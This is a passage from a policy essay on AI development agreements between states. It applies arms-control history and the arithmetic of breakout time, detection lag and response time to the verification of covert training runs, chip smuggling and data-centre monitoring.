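# Designing AI safety agreements that tolerate long detection lags

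## What a detection lag does to an agreement

In an AI safety agreement, states or companies promise each other to limit their development of advanced AI systems or to disclose it. Each party needs ways to verify that the others are complying, such as inspections, records, satellite images and intercepted signals. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of a violation until another party is confident enough to act on it. For a well-hidden project, it could be a year or more.

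A long lag can defeat an agreement even if the other parties eventually catch every violator. Suppose a state secretly finishes training a forbidden system in month ten, and its rival finds out in month fourteen. The rival may even have proof, but the discovery does not protect it, because the system already exists. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that its owner can copy to other sites, so sealing or destroying the computers that produced it does not eliminate it. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI limits, Mark Daley (2026) writes that a regime which finds a training run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

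### Nitze's standard and Iklé's question

American arms negotiators faced the same problem with nuclear missiles. One of them, Paul Nitze, gave the best-known standard for solving it in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles. He told senators that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

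The "militarily significant" standard tolerates small violations. A state with thousands of warheads could accept a few dozen hidden ones on the other side. Verification can't give certainty, so someone has to decide how much evasion is too much. Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is framed around that question. AI agreements may be able to tolerate much less evasion, since one successful training run could be the entire violation.

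The rest of Nitze's standard is about time. Earlier in the 1980s, the Reagan administration had replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter test of "effective" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, this meant more emphasis on on-site inspection. Nitze's version depends less on the number of inspectors than on whether they report in time, so a treaty with very few can pass if cheating is slow.

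Detecting a violation in time is only half of the standard, because the other parties must also respond to it. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection* (1961) that a government tempted to cheat fears what others will do when they discover the cheating, not discovery itself. If they will probably do nothing, good sensors deter very little. The record since then gives Iklé some support. Edward Ifft, a former American negotiator, judges responses to violations to be probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A 2009 checklist in The Foreign Service Journal for deciding whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable" includes whether there are enough remedies and whether the parties can use them soon enough to reverse the damage.

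### The margin

Nitze's standard and Iklé's question fit into one line of arithmetic. *Breakout time* is the time a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to reach the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. (Nuclear analysts use the term more narrowly, as with Iran, for the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.) *Response time* runs from confident detection until a response actually stops or offsets the violation. Then:

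margin = breakout time − detection lag − response time

The agreement protects its parties only if they can detect a violation and respond before the violator finishes. If the dangerous system takes 30 months of secret work, and the other party needs 12 months to find out and 6 to respond, that leaves a margin of 12 months. If the system takes only 10 months, the violator finishes 8 months before the other party can respond. The detection lag is a year in both cases, so the lag alone is a poor guide to whether an agreement is safe.

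Detection lag and response time are both easy to underestimate. The detection lag lasts until a government concludes that a violation has occurred. If its analysts notice an odd pattern of electricity use in month 3 and the government argues about it until month 12, the lag is 12 months. Response time lasts until the response affects the violator. If a government declares sanctions in month 12 but they don't deprive the violator of anything until month 18, the response time ends in month 18. A median lag of 12 months means that half of all violations take longer than that to find, so an agreement with a margin of exactly zero at the median leaves its parties unprotected about half the time.

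A designer can try to improve any of the three terms. Tighter limits can lengthen breakout time, advance preparation can shorten the response, and more access can shorten the lag. Demands for more access have a discouraging history in arms control. Daley recalls the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, weighed against how much spying the inspections would allow. The negotiators did not close the gap, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

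Daley expects the same problem to be worse with AI. Data that show whether a state is complying can also show how fast it could mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. The inspected state therefore restricts the data, which leaves doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state use that doubt to demand still more access. The technical means of shortening the lag are also unfinished. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches (oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and checks built into infrastructure) and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Designers would do well to assume that some lag will remain and to work on the other two terms as well.

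### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

The most straightforward thing to monitor in AI development is *compute*, meaning the processing power used to build or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, while total FLOP measures how big a job is, much as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. Chips vary a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022 and can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or a thousand trillion. Chips in a large cluster rarely reach their peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The size of a job is therefore:

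total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak in use × seconds

Developers *train* a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers over months of computation on thousands of linked chips. *Running* a model, which specialists call inference, means using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. This work divides into many small jobs that need much less coordination. The same chips can do both, which affects the margin in two ways. Inspectors cannot tell from a data centre's electricity bill alone whether it is training or running models. And a violator who finishes a secret training run already owns the chips to run many copies of the model, so there may be little delay before it is used.

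A *compute threshold* is a number of total FLOP above which a training run falls under some rule. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use such thresholds to decide which developers must give information to the authorities. Compute is attractive because one can count it before the system exists, whereas one can test the system's abilities only afterwards, which is late for an agreement that has to tolerate detection lag. Daley defends training compute as a near-term target for verification on these grounds, since a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and so leaves evidence while it is under way.

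Compute is a proxy for capability, though, and the relation between the two shifts. *Algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability as methods improve, means that a run below the threshold may eventually produce capabilities that once required a run above it. Developers can also get new abilities out of an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem, which requires no new training run that others could detect. Daley concludes that a threshold governs a warning indicator rather than capability itself, and that the parties will have to keep revising it.

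### Warning pacts, caps and halts

Agreements on AI development differ in what they forbid, and so in what inspectors must be able to see. A *warning pact* requires each party to tell the others before it starts a large training run. A *cap* limits the size of training runs or how fast capabilities may grow. A *halt* stops the training of more advanced systems, either for a fixed time or until the parties agree to resume.

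Daley's reference case is a warning pact between the United States and China. It would require each country to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and open it to monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access where they did not match. The secretariat has to establish that no large undeclared run is going on, but it does not need to judge whether a declared run is too big.

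Daley calls a warning pact a weaker bargain than a cap, and plausible only if both sides expect to go on developing AI, neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and the burden of mobilising in an emergency would outweigh any gain from concealment. If a lead might prove decisive, the state in front has little reason to join. The parties get only advance notice from the pact, so a notice that comes after the run breaks the promise completely. The damage may still be limited, because the injured party has kept developing its own systems and can respond with them.

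Under a cap, inspectors have to measure as well as search. To check that a declared run stayed under the ceiling, Daley notes, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how heavily the operator uses them and what they are computing, and this is the information that states and companies most want to keep secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes something close to a cap. He wants companies and then governments to limit the rate of progress, which he says does not mean halting training. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks the possible international deals by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit"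 on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. Detection lag weakens this comparison, because a hidden missile adds one to a stock of thousands, while a hidden run that passes the ceiling may put the violator ahead of everyone who respected it.

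A halt is the easiest of the three to define, since any large training run breaks it and there is no need to measure by how much. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, mentions a similar domestic proposal in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders' push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A halt is harder to check, because data centres would stay open to run existing models and inspectors would have to tell that work from training across a whole economy. Late discovery would probably also do the most harm under a halt, since everyone else would have stood still and a rival that wanted to catch up would have to reassemble its teams first. However, a violator would have no legal frontier development to copy from, so it might take longer to reach dangerous capabilities.

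### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has announced any limit on training runs or any duty to declare them. Berkowitz reported that on 12 September, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei conceded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China allows. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS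 News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI, while *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. Their next meeting is due in mid-December,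 at the G20 summit in Miami.

A channel for reporting incidents falls short of a warning pact because governments choose what to share and nobody checks what they leave out.

### An illustrative case

In a hypothetical agreement, two states ban undeclared training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Either state may exceed that limit if it declares the run and opens it to monitoring, as in Daley's reference case. But one state has undeclared chips that inspectors cannot see.

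| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Threshold for declaring a training run | 10^27 FLOP |
| Median detection lag | 12 months |
| Response time | 6 months |
| Hidden chips in one state | 100,000 H100e |
| Peak speed of each H100e | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Share of the peak in use | 40% |

These round numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any country's hidden stock or of how quickly any intelligence service would find it.

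At 40% use, the hidden chips deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. A secret run on all of them reaches 10^27 FLOP after 289 days, roughly nine and a half months. In the median case, the other state becomes confident of the violation in month 12, two and a half months after the run passed that threshold. Its response takes effect in month 18, by which time the hidden chips could have performed about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

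Whether the agreement has failed depends on how much compute the capability that the two states fear requires. If a run of 10^27 FLOP is enough, breakout time is nine and a half months and the margin is minus eight and a half months. If the capability needs 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, the margin is about zero, and the states are safe in only half of the cases. If it needs much more than that, they have time to act. This calculation assumes a single uninterrupted run. It leaves out the trial runs and failures that would slow a real covert project, and the algorithmic progress that would speed it up.

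## How late past violations were discovered

The illustrative agreement assumes a median detection lag of 12 months. In seven well-documented arms control violations since the 1970s, the median time from the start of the violation to a confident finding was about six years, and the shortest was about two. The table gives four dates for each case: when the violation began, when outsiders first suspected it, when a government or inspectorate was confident enough to act, and when a response stopped or offset it.

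| Case | Start | First suspicion | Confident finding | Effective response | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the treaty took force | 1979–80 | October 1989 | Partial, from 1992 | Suspicion to finding |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | About 1979 | July 1983 | January 1984 | Dismantling, from May 1990 | Finding to response |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1980s | June–July 1991 | 1991–92 | Start to suspicion |
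| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | By August 2002 | February 2003 | Pause in late 2003; firmer limits in January 2016 | Finding to response |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006–07 | About 2007 | 2009 | January 2016 | Finding to response |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2003 | Spring 2007 | 6 September 2007 | Suspicion to finding |
| 9M729 missile, Russia | Mid-2000s | 2008 | July 2014 | None; the treaty ended in August 2019 | Finding to response |

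The start dates are the least certain because they come from later admissions or from analysts working backwards. In four of the seven cases, the longest wait came after the finding. The exceptions are Iraq, which had just lost a war; Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed; and the Soviet biological weapons programme, which outsiders suspected for about ten years before they were sure.

### What exposed each violation

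The Krasnoyarsk radar was the easiest case to judge. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the two superpowers to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, an American satellite first detected the Siberian site in July 1983, several years after construction began. Photographs showed analysts that the radar stood far inland and faced the wrong way. Within six months the Reagan administration told Congress that it was almost certainly a violation. Soviet officials insisted that the radar tracked objects in space, but in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that its orientation broke the treaty.

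Satellite images were much less help in discovering the reactor that Syria built at Al Kibar with North Korean assistance. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how US intelligence built its case. Analysts judged in 2003 that dealings between the two countries were probably nuclear, learned of a project in eastern Syria in 2005, and then found a large unidentified building there. But Syria had disguised the reactor hall with thin walls and a false roof, and the building had no visible cooling system or heavy electrical supply. Photographs taken inside the building convinced the analysts in the spring of 2007, after they had matched its windows, doors and ducts with overhead images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to reach its own judgement from debris and soil samples, and called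 the building "very likely" a reactor only in May 2011. The detection lag under an agreement therefore depends on who has to be confident that a violation occurred.

Russia hid its development of the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by splitting the tests between two kinds of launcher. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it let a party test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises the account that Daniel Coats, then the US intelligence chief, gave in 2018. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, so an analyst had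 to know that both involved the same missile to see that Russia was developing a banned weapon. The treaty's inspections were over by then. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, an arrangement that expired in 2001.

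The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest of the seven violations and the slowest to confirm. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the leadership approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty banning such weapons. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many under nominally civilian bodies. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it.

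An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave Western analysts their first strong clue. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified paper filed with the records of a White House meeting in March 1980, concluded that there was a high probability of an active weapons programme at a facility in the city. The State Department dissented: it accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The CIA also consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who, the National Security Archive recounts, doubted the emerging consensus that an accidental release had caused the deaths. Meselson pointed out that the sources were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The argument lasted until late October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. (Meselson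 later led a study that traced the deaths to the military facility.)

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's enrichment work only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. Through the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings, some of them at the same site. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) write that the IAEA's safeguards largely missed the programme. Iraq's purchases abroad had raised suspicions by the end of the decade, but not about the enrichment method it was spending the most on. In June 1991, with new powers from the Security Council and a tip from a defector, inspectors photographed trucks carrying off huge electromagnets used to separate uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the programme the next month.

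An exile group publicly identified Iran's Natanz site in August 2002, and inspectors who visited in February 2003 found more than a hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran said the rules it then followed required it to report a plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. Western intelligence agencies had watched Fordow, a site Iran was building inside a mountain, for some time before the United States, Britain and France announced it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the site a few days earlier.

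### The years between finding and response

Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long a response can take after detection. The United States noticed worrying activity as early as 2008, began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced its finding in July 2014. Russia denied the violation. The two governments took the dispute to the treaty's commission in November 2016 but made no progress, and Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month. The United States adopted diplomatic, military and economic measures in December 2017, announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty, and left on 2 August 2019. Withdrawal came about five years after the public finding, and Russia kept its missile. Leaving freed the United States to build similar missiles, so it may count as a very late offset.

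The United States delayed partly because the violation was tolerable. In early 2017 James Mattis, then the nominee for defence secretary, told the Senate in written answers that the violation would give Russia no significant military advantage. By Nitze's standard, the United States could safely wait. It also wanted to save the treaty, so it spent years trying to persuade Russia to comply, during which Russia faced little penalty for refusing.

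The Soviet case went no better, although few people would call biological weapons tolerable. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites, then dragged out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to many of the civilian sites, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

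Detection changed little where governments had no good response. A CIA article on intelligence and nuclear proliferation notes that once the programmes of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were fully under way, American policymakers concluded they lacked strong means to block them.

Slow construction made up for the delays with the radar and the reactor. The Soviet Union stopped work on the radar in October 1987, the year American analysts had expected it to start operating. *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports the foreign minister's admission two years later, and *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports the first signs of demolition the following May. The Syrian reactor was nearing completion when Israel destroyed it, with perhaps weeks or months of testing left. If the aim was to prevent a working reactor,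 breakout time was a little over six years. The detection lag took up about six of those years and the response took four or five months, leaving a margin of between a few weeks and a few months. The margin was larger if the aim was to prevent a bomb, since American officials had found no plant for extracting the plutonium.

### Estimates that ran too high

Governments have also been confident about weapons that did not exist. In the mid-1950s American estimators expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade, but it built fewer than 200. In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, they thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, which led to fears of a "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and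 25 launchers. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to measure how common such errors were in a 2014 article in *Intelligence and National Security*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It compares what American intelligence believed about each programme with what historians later learned, and tests explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions. Overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates, and policy was the main cause. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery reported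 in 2010 that the United States had overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery gives North Korea as an example of policy shaping estimates, because American warnings about a uranium programme there grew more ominous than the evidence justified as relations worsened in the early 2000s.

Other scholars have reached different results with different samples. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, counting only formal assessments sent to senior decision-makers. It found that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except where they expected an arms race. In 1965, British intelligence thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 it thought a weapons programme was unlikely within five years and promised policymakers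 six months' warning of an atmospheric test, though it acknowledged that India could prepare a demonstration explosion in secret. It gave no warning before India tested a device underground in May 1974. A related comparison described in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that underestimates were more common than overestimates like the one on Iraq, and that assessments of larger programmes were less accurate. Scholars have also examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions made between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80 percent of those they could test were right, and most of the errors came early in the period.

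These results can coexist, because an agency can exaggerate how fast a known programme is moving and still miss a hidden one. American intelligence made both kinds of error about Iraq, missing much of its work before 1991 and reporting work in 2002 that did not exist. Either error could harm an AI agreement, because a missed violation leaves the other party unprotected and a false accusation may end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

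### Why estimates err both ways

Analysts who lack information about a rival tend to assume that it does things the way their own country does, an error known as *mirror-imaging*. The United States had used electromagnets to enrich uranium during the Second World War and then largely abandoned the method as wasteful, so few people looked for it in Iraq. The Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares* recounts that in August 1964, American satellite photographs showed a Chinese test site that would be ready in about two months. The CIA doubted that a test was so close because it assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and that a small reactor could not supply enough until mid-1965. China tested a bomb that October, using enriched uranium.

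*Worst-case reasoning* pushes estimates up, whereas mirror-imaging can produce errors in either direction. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes estimators who hedged towards the most plausible bad case. They believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to buy more defense than it needed. This reasoning left out the possibility that the Soviet Union was partly reacting to American forces, in which case the extra forces could create the threat they were meant to guard against.

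The third cause is overcorrection. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, when American intelligence had not expected one until 1953 or later (Houghton, 2014, *(W)Archives*). Within a decade, American analysts had overestimated Soviet forces in the bomber and missile gaps. Their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers then ran too low, year after year, through the 1960s (Wohlstetter, 1974). In Iraq, having missed so much before 1991, analysts were slow to believe in 2002 that little was left. That error led to reforms. In The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013), Thomas Fingar, who took charge of analysis across the agencies after the 2004 reform law, describes new training and a system of independent second opinions.

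The officials who briefed reporters on Al Kibar said earlier experience had taught them to separate evidence from assessment. They were certain that the building was a reactor and could see no purpose for it other than weapons. But they had only "low confidence" that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no other parts of one. George W. Bush later cited this judgement as a reason for refusing Israel's request to bomb the site. The more careful standard of proof thus made an American response less likely in a case where the analysts were probably right.

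Agencies can be overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys of about 2,000 national security officials. Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. The surveys tested quick judgements rather than finished intelligence reports, which go through more review. Still, the detection lag ends when someone is "confident enough to act", and a government may have a much weaker case than it thinks.

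### The violations nobody found

The table includes only violations that someone discovered. It omits programmes that stayed secret or ended before anyone noticed, and these would have the longest lags. The median of six years is therefore probably too low as an estimate for all violations, but it is impossible to tell from these cases by how much.

The known cases also tend to involve things that are hard to hide, such as a radar many storeys high, a reactor on a river and an enrichment plant under a mountain. Laboratory work is much less visible. South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium with lasers in 2000. Both became known in 2004, when the South Korean government reported them.

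The record is also missing some short lags, because a government that spots a violation early and stops it with a private threat may leave no public trace. Scholars cannot correct for this with intelligence agencies' own statistics. Friedman (2014) observes that American intelligence has never systematically measured the accuracy of its estimates and has instead held inquiries into prominent failures. A designer can conclude from the historical record that lags of several years are common, but should not treat six years as a measured average.

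### What the Additional Protocol changed after Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. This told them little about material or buildings the state had not declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but North Korea refused one in 1993 and the request led to a crisis.

The agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to deal with undeclared activity. A state that adopts a protocol based on it must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of enrichment. They can therefore check whether a declaration is complete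 as well as accurate. South Korea's disclosures came with its first declaration under the protocol, so the new reporting duty exposed work that inspectors might never have found.

The protocol binds only states that accept it. More than 140 have, but Syria had not when it built Al Kibar, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Its history also shows that verification tends to improve after a failure. Allison and Herzog point out that detection methods have advanced in bursts after crises, while the technologies that help violators improve steadily. Designers of AI agreements can copy the protocol's requirement to declare the supply chain along with the finished product, but they may not get a chance to add it after the first missed violation.

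### What carries over to AI

Chips are much easier to hide than centrifuge plants. A single chip fits in a suitcase, and chips have so many civilian uses that owning one doesn't prove a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. In this respect the Soviet biological programme is a closer precedent than the nuclear cases. Western analysts knew of suspicious Soviet facilities for years but could not show what went on inside them.

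Large numbers of chips in one place are harder to hide. If the 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents in the illustrative agreement were actual H100s, they would draw about 140 megawatts with their servers and cooling, and nearly all of that would leave the building as heat. The Al Kibar reactor, which was similar in size to a North Korean one, would have produced roughly 25 megawatts of heat, and Syria had to lay pipes to the Euphrates to cool it. A hidden data centre would need to shed more than five times as much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose power-grid data as one part of a global monitoring network, alongside semiconductor exports and cloud computing records. Electricity use can lead inspectors to a site, but as with the building at Al Kibar, they would probably need evidence from inside to know its purpose. A violator could also divide the chips among several smaller sites, though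 the chips would then work together somewhat more slowly.

Inspectors would also have much less time to detect an AI violation. Iran and Syria violated their commitments while they were still building, so the other parties had years to notice before there was anything dangerous to stop. Under the illustrative agreement, owning a data centre is legal, and the violation might not start until a secret training run does. That run reaches the threshold in nine and a half months, less than half the shortest lag in the table. Inspectors would have to detect the run far faster than their predecessors detected any past violation, unless the agreement also requires states to declare the chips and buildings that must be in place before it starts.

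## Estimating the lag for AI

A *covert project* is a secret effort by a party to an agreement, or by someone inside its territory, to do what the agreement forbids. The violator gathers hidden chips and then begins the forbidden work. A foreign analyst notices a first indication. Later, perhaps much later, a government or inspectorate becomes confident. In the illustrative agreement, where data centres are legal, the detection lag starts only when the forbidden work begins. Clues from the gathering stage still help, because an agency that already suspects a building can confirm a run inside it sooner.

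No agreement of this kind exists, so nobody has measured how long it takes to discover a covert AI project. The evidence covers parts of the process: smuggled chips, data centres, researchers, and what companies know about their own models.

### Chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the chips still arrive. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the Washington research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, through uncredentialed companies and as part of multimillion-dollar contracts. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS published the report in September 2026, so the public learned of the university purchases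 8 to 14 months after they happened, and of the earliest shipments after about three years. Governments may have known sooner.

The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments contained about 440 more. The total is about 500 chips, or half a percent of the hidden stock in the illustrative agreement. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they count only chips that a document or trade record mentions explicitly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also draws on indictments and press reports, documents the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, against a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total. More than half of the smuggled compute may therefore have left no public trace.

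Records often show that chips moved but not who ended up with them. Kondi's largest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The imports were known, but it is unclear whether the company's owners have ties to China. In a separate case, Singapore prosecutors charged several people with fraud in February 2025. They allege that one defendant told an American supplier that his Singapore company would use a batch of servers, then sent the servers to Malaysia and on to an unidentified third destination.

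Some of the smuggling has state support. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security has run a campaign against Western export controls for at least two years. A working group under the ministry's chief, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips and gathers intelligence on the industry's supply chains. The Times relied on serving and former officials in Asia, the United States and Europe, so several governments knew of the campaign before the public did. But a government can know about the campaign without knowing which building holds the chips. An agency that studies supply chains probably also learns which records its rivals watch.

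Smuggling is an imperfect guide to detection under an agreement, because export controls don't require anyone to account for every chip after its sale. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that an agreement could track new chips from the factory onwards, because very few companies can make them. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. They would start from a partial list, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

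### Sites

Large numbers of chips need power and cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of large sites, built from satellite images, building permits and company documents. Epoch's researchers measure the chillers and cooling towers around a building to estimate the site's power use, then convert that into H100e. In late 2025 the database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of all the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch had started with the biggest sites in one country, so the other 85 percent was not necessarily hidden.

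The estimates have a wide margin of error. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that a site's real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on fan speed. A building that seems to hold 50,000 H100e might hold 100,000. Epoch also expects to miss some obscure sites, and it notes that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

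Analysts may miss small data centres in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack the usual visual signs. Even at large sites, water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, and operators in hot countries sometimes put the electrical substation indoors too. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Their figure is an estimate of the smallest site that a determined search would catch, whereas the Federation's range describes sites that are easy to recognise in public images.

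On either figure, 100,000 H100s in one place would stand out, since they draw around 130 to 140 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, puts growth in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that held from 2022 to 2026, the newest chips could supply 100,000 H100e with a little over 20 megawatts. The catalogue also cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. It warns that a state might power a site covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

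Construction gives analysts extra time. Builders at the sites Epoch AI tracks took 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to reach a gigawatt. A covert site would be much smaller and quicker to build, but satellites could still photograph it for months before any run began. A violator who moves chips into an existing factory avoids most of this exposure.

### People and capabilities

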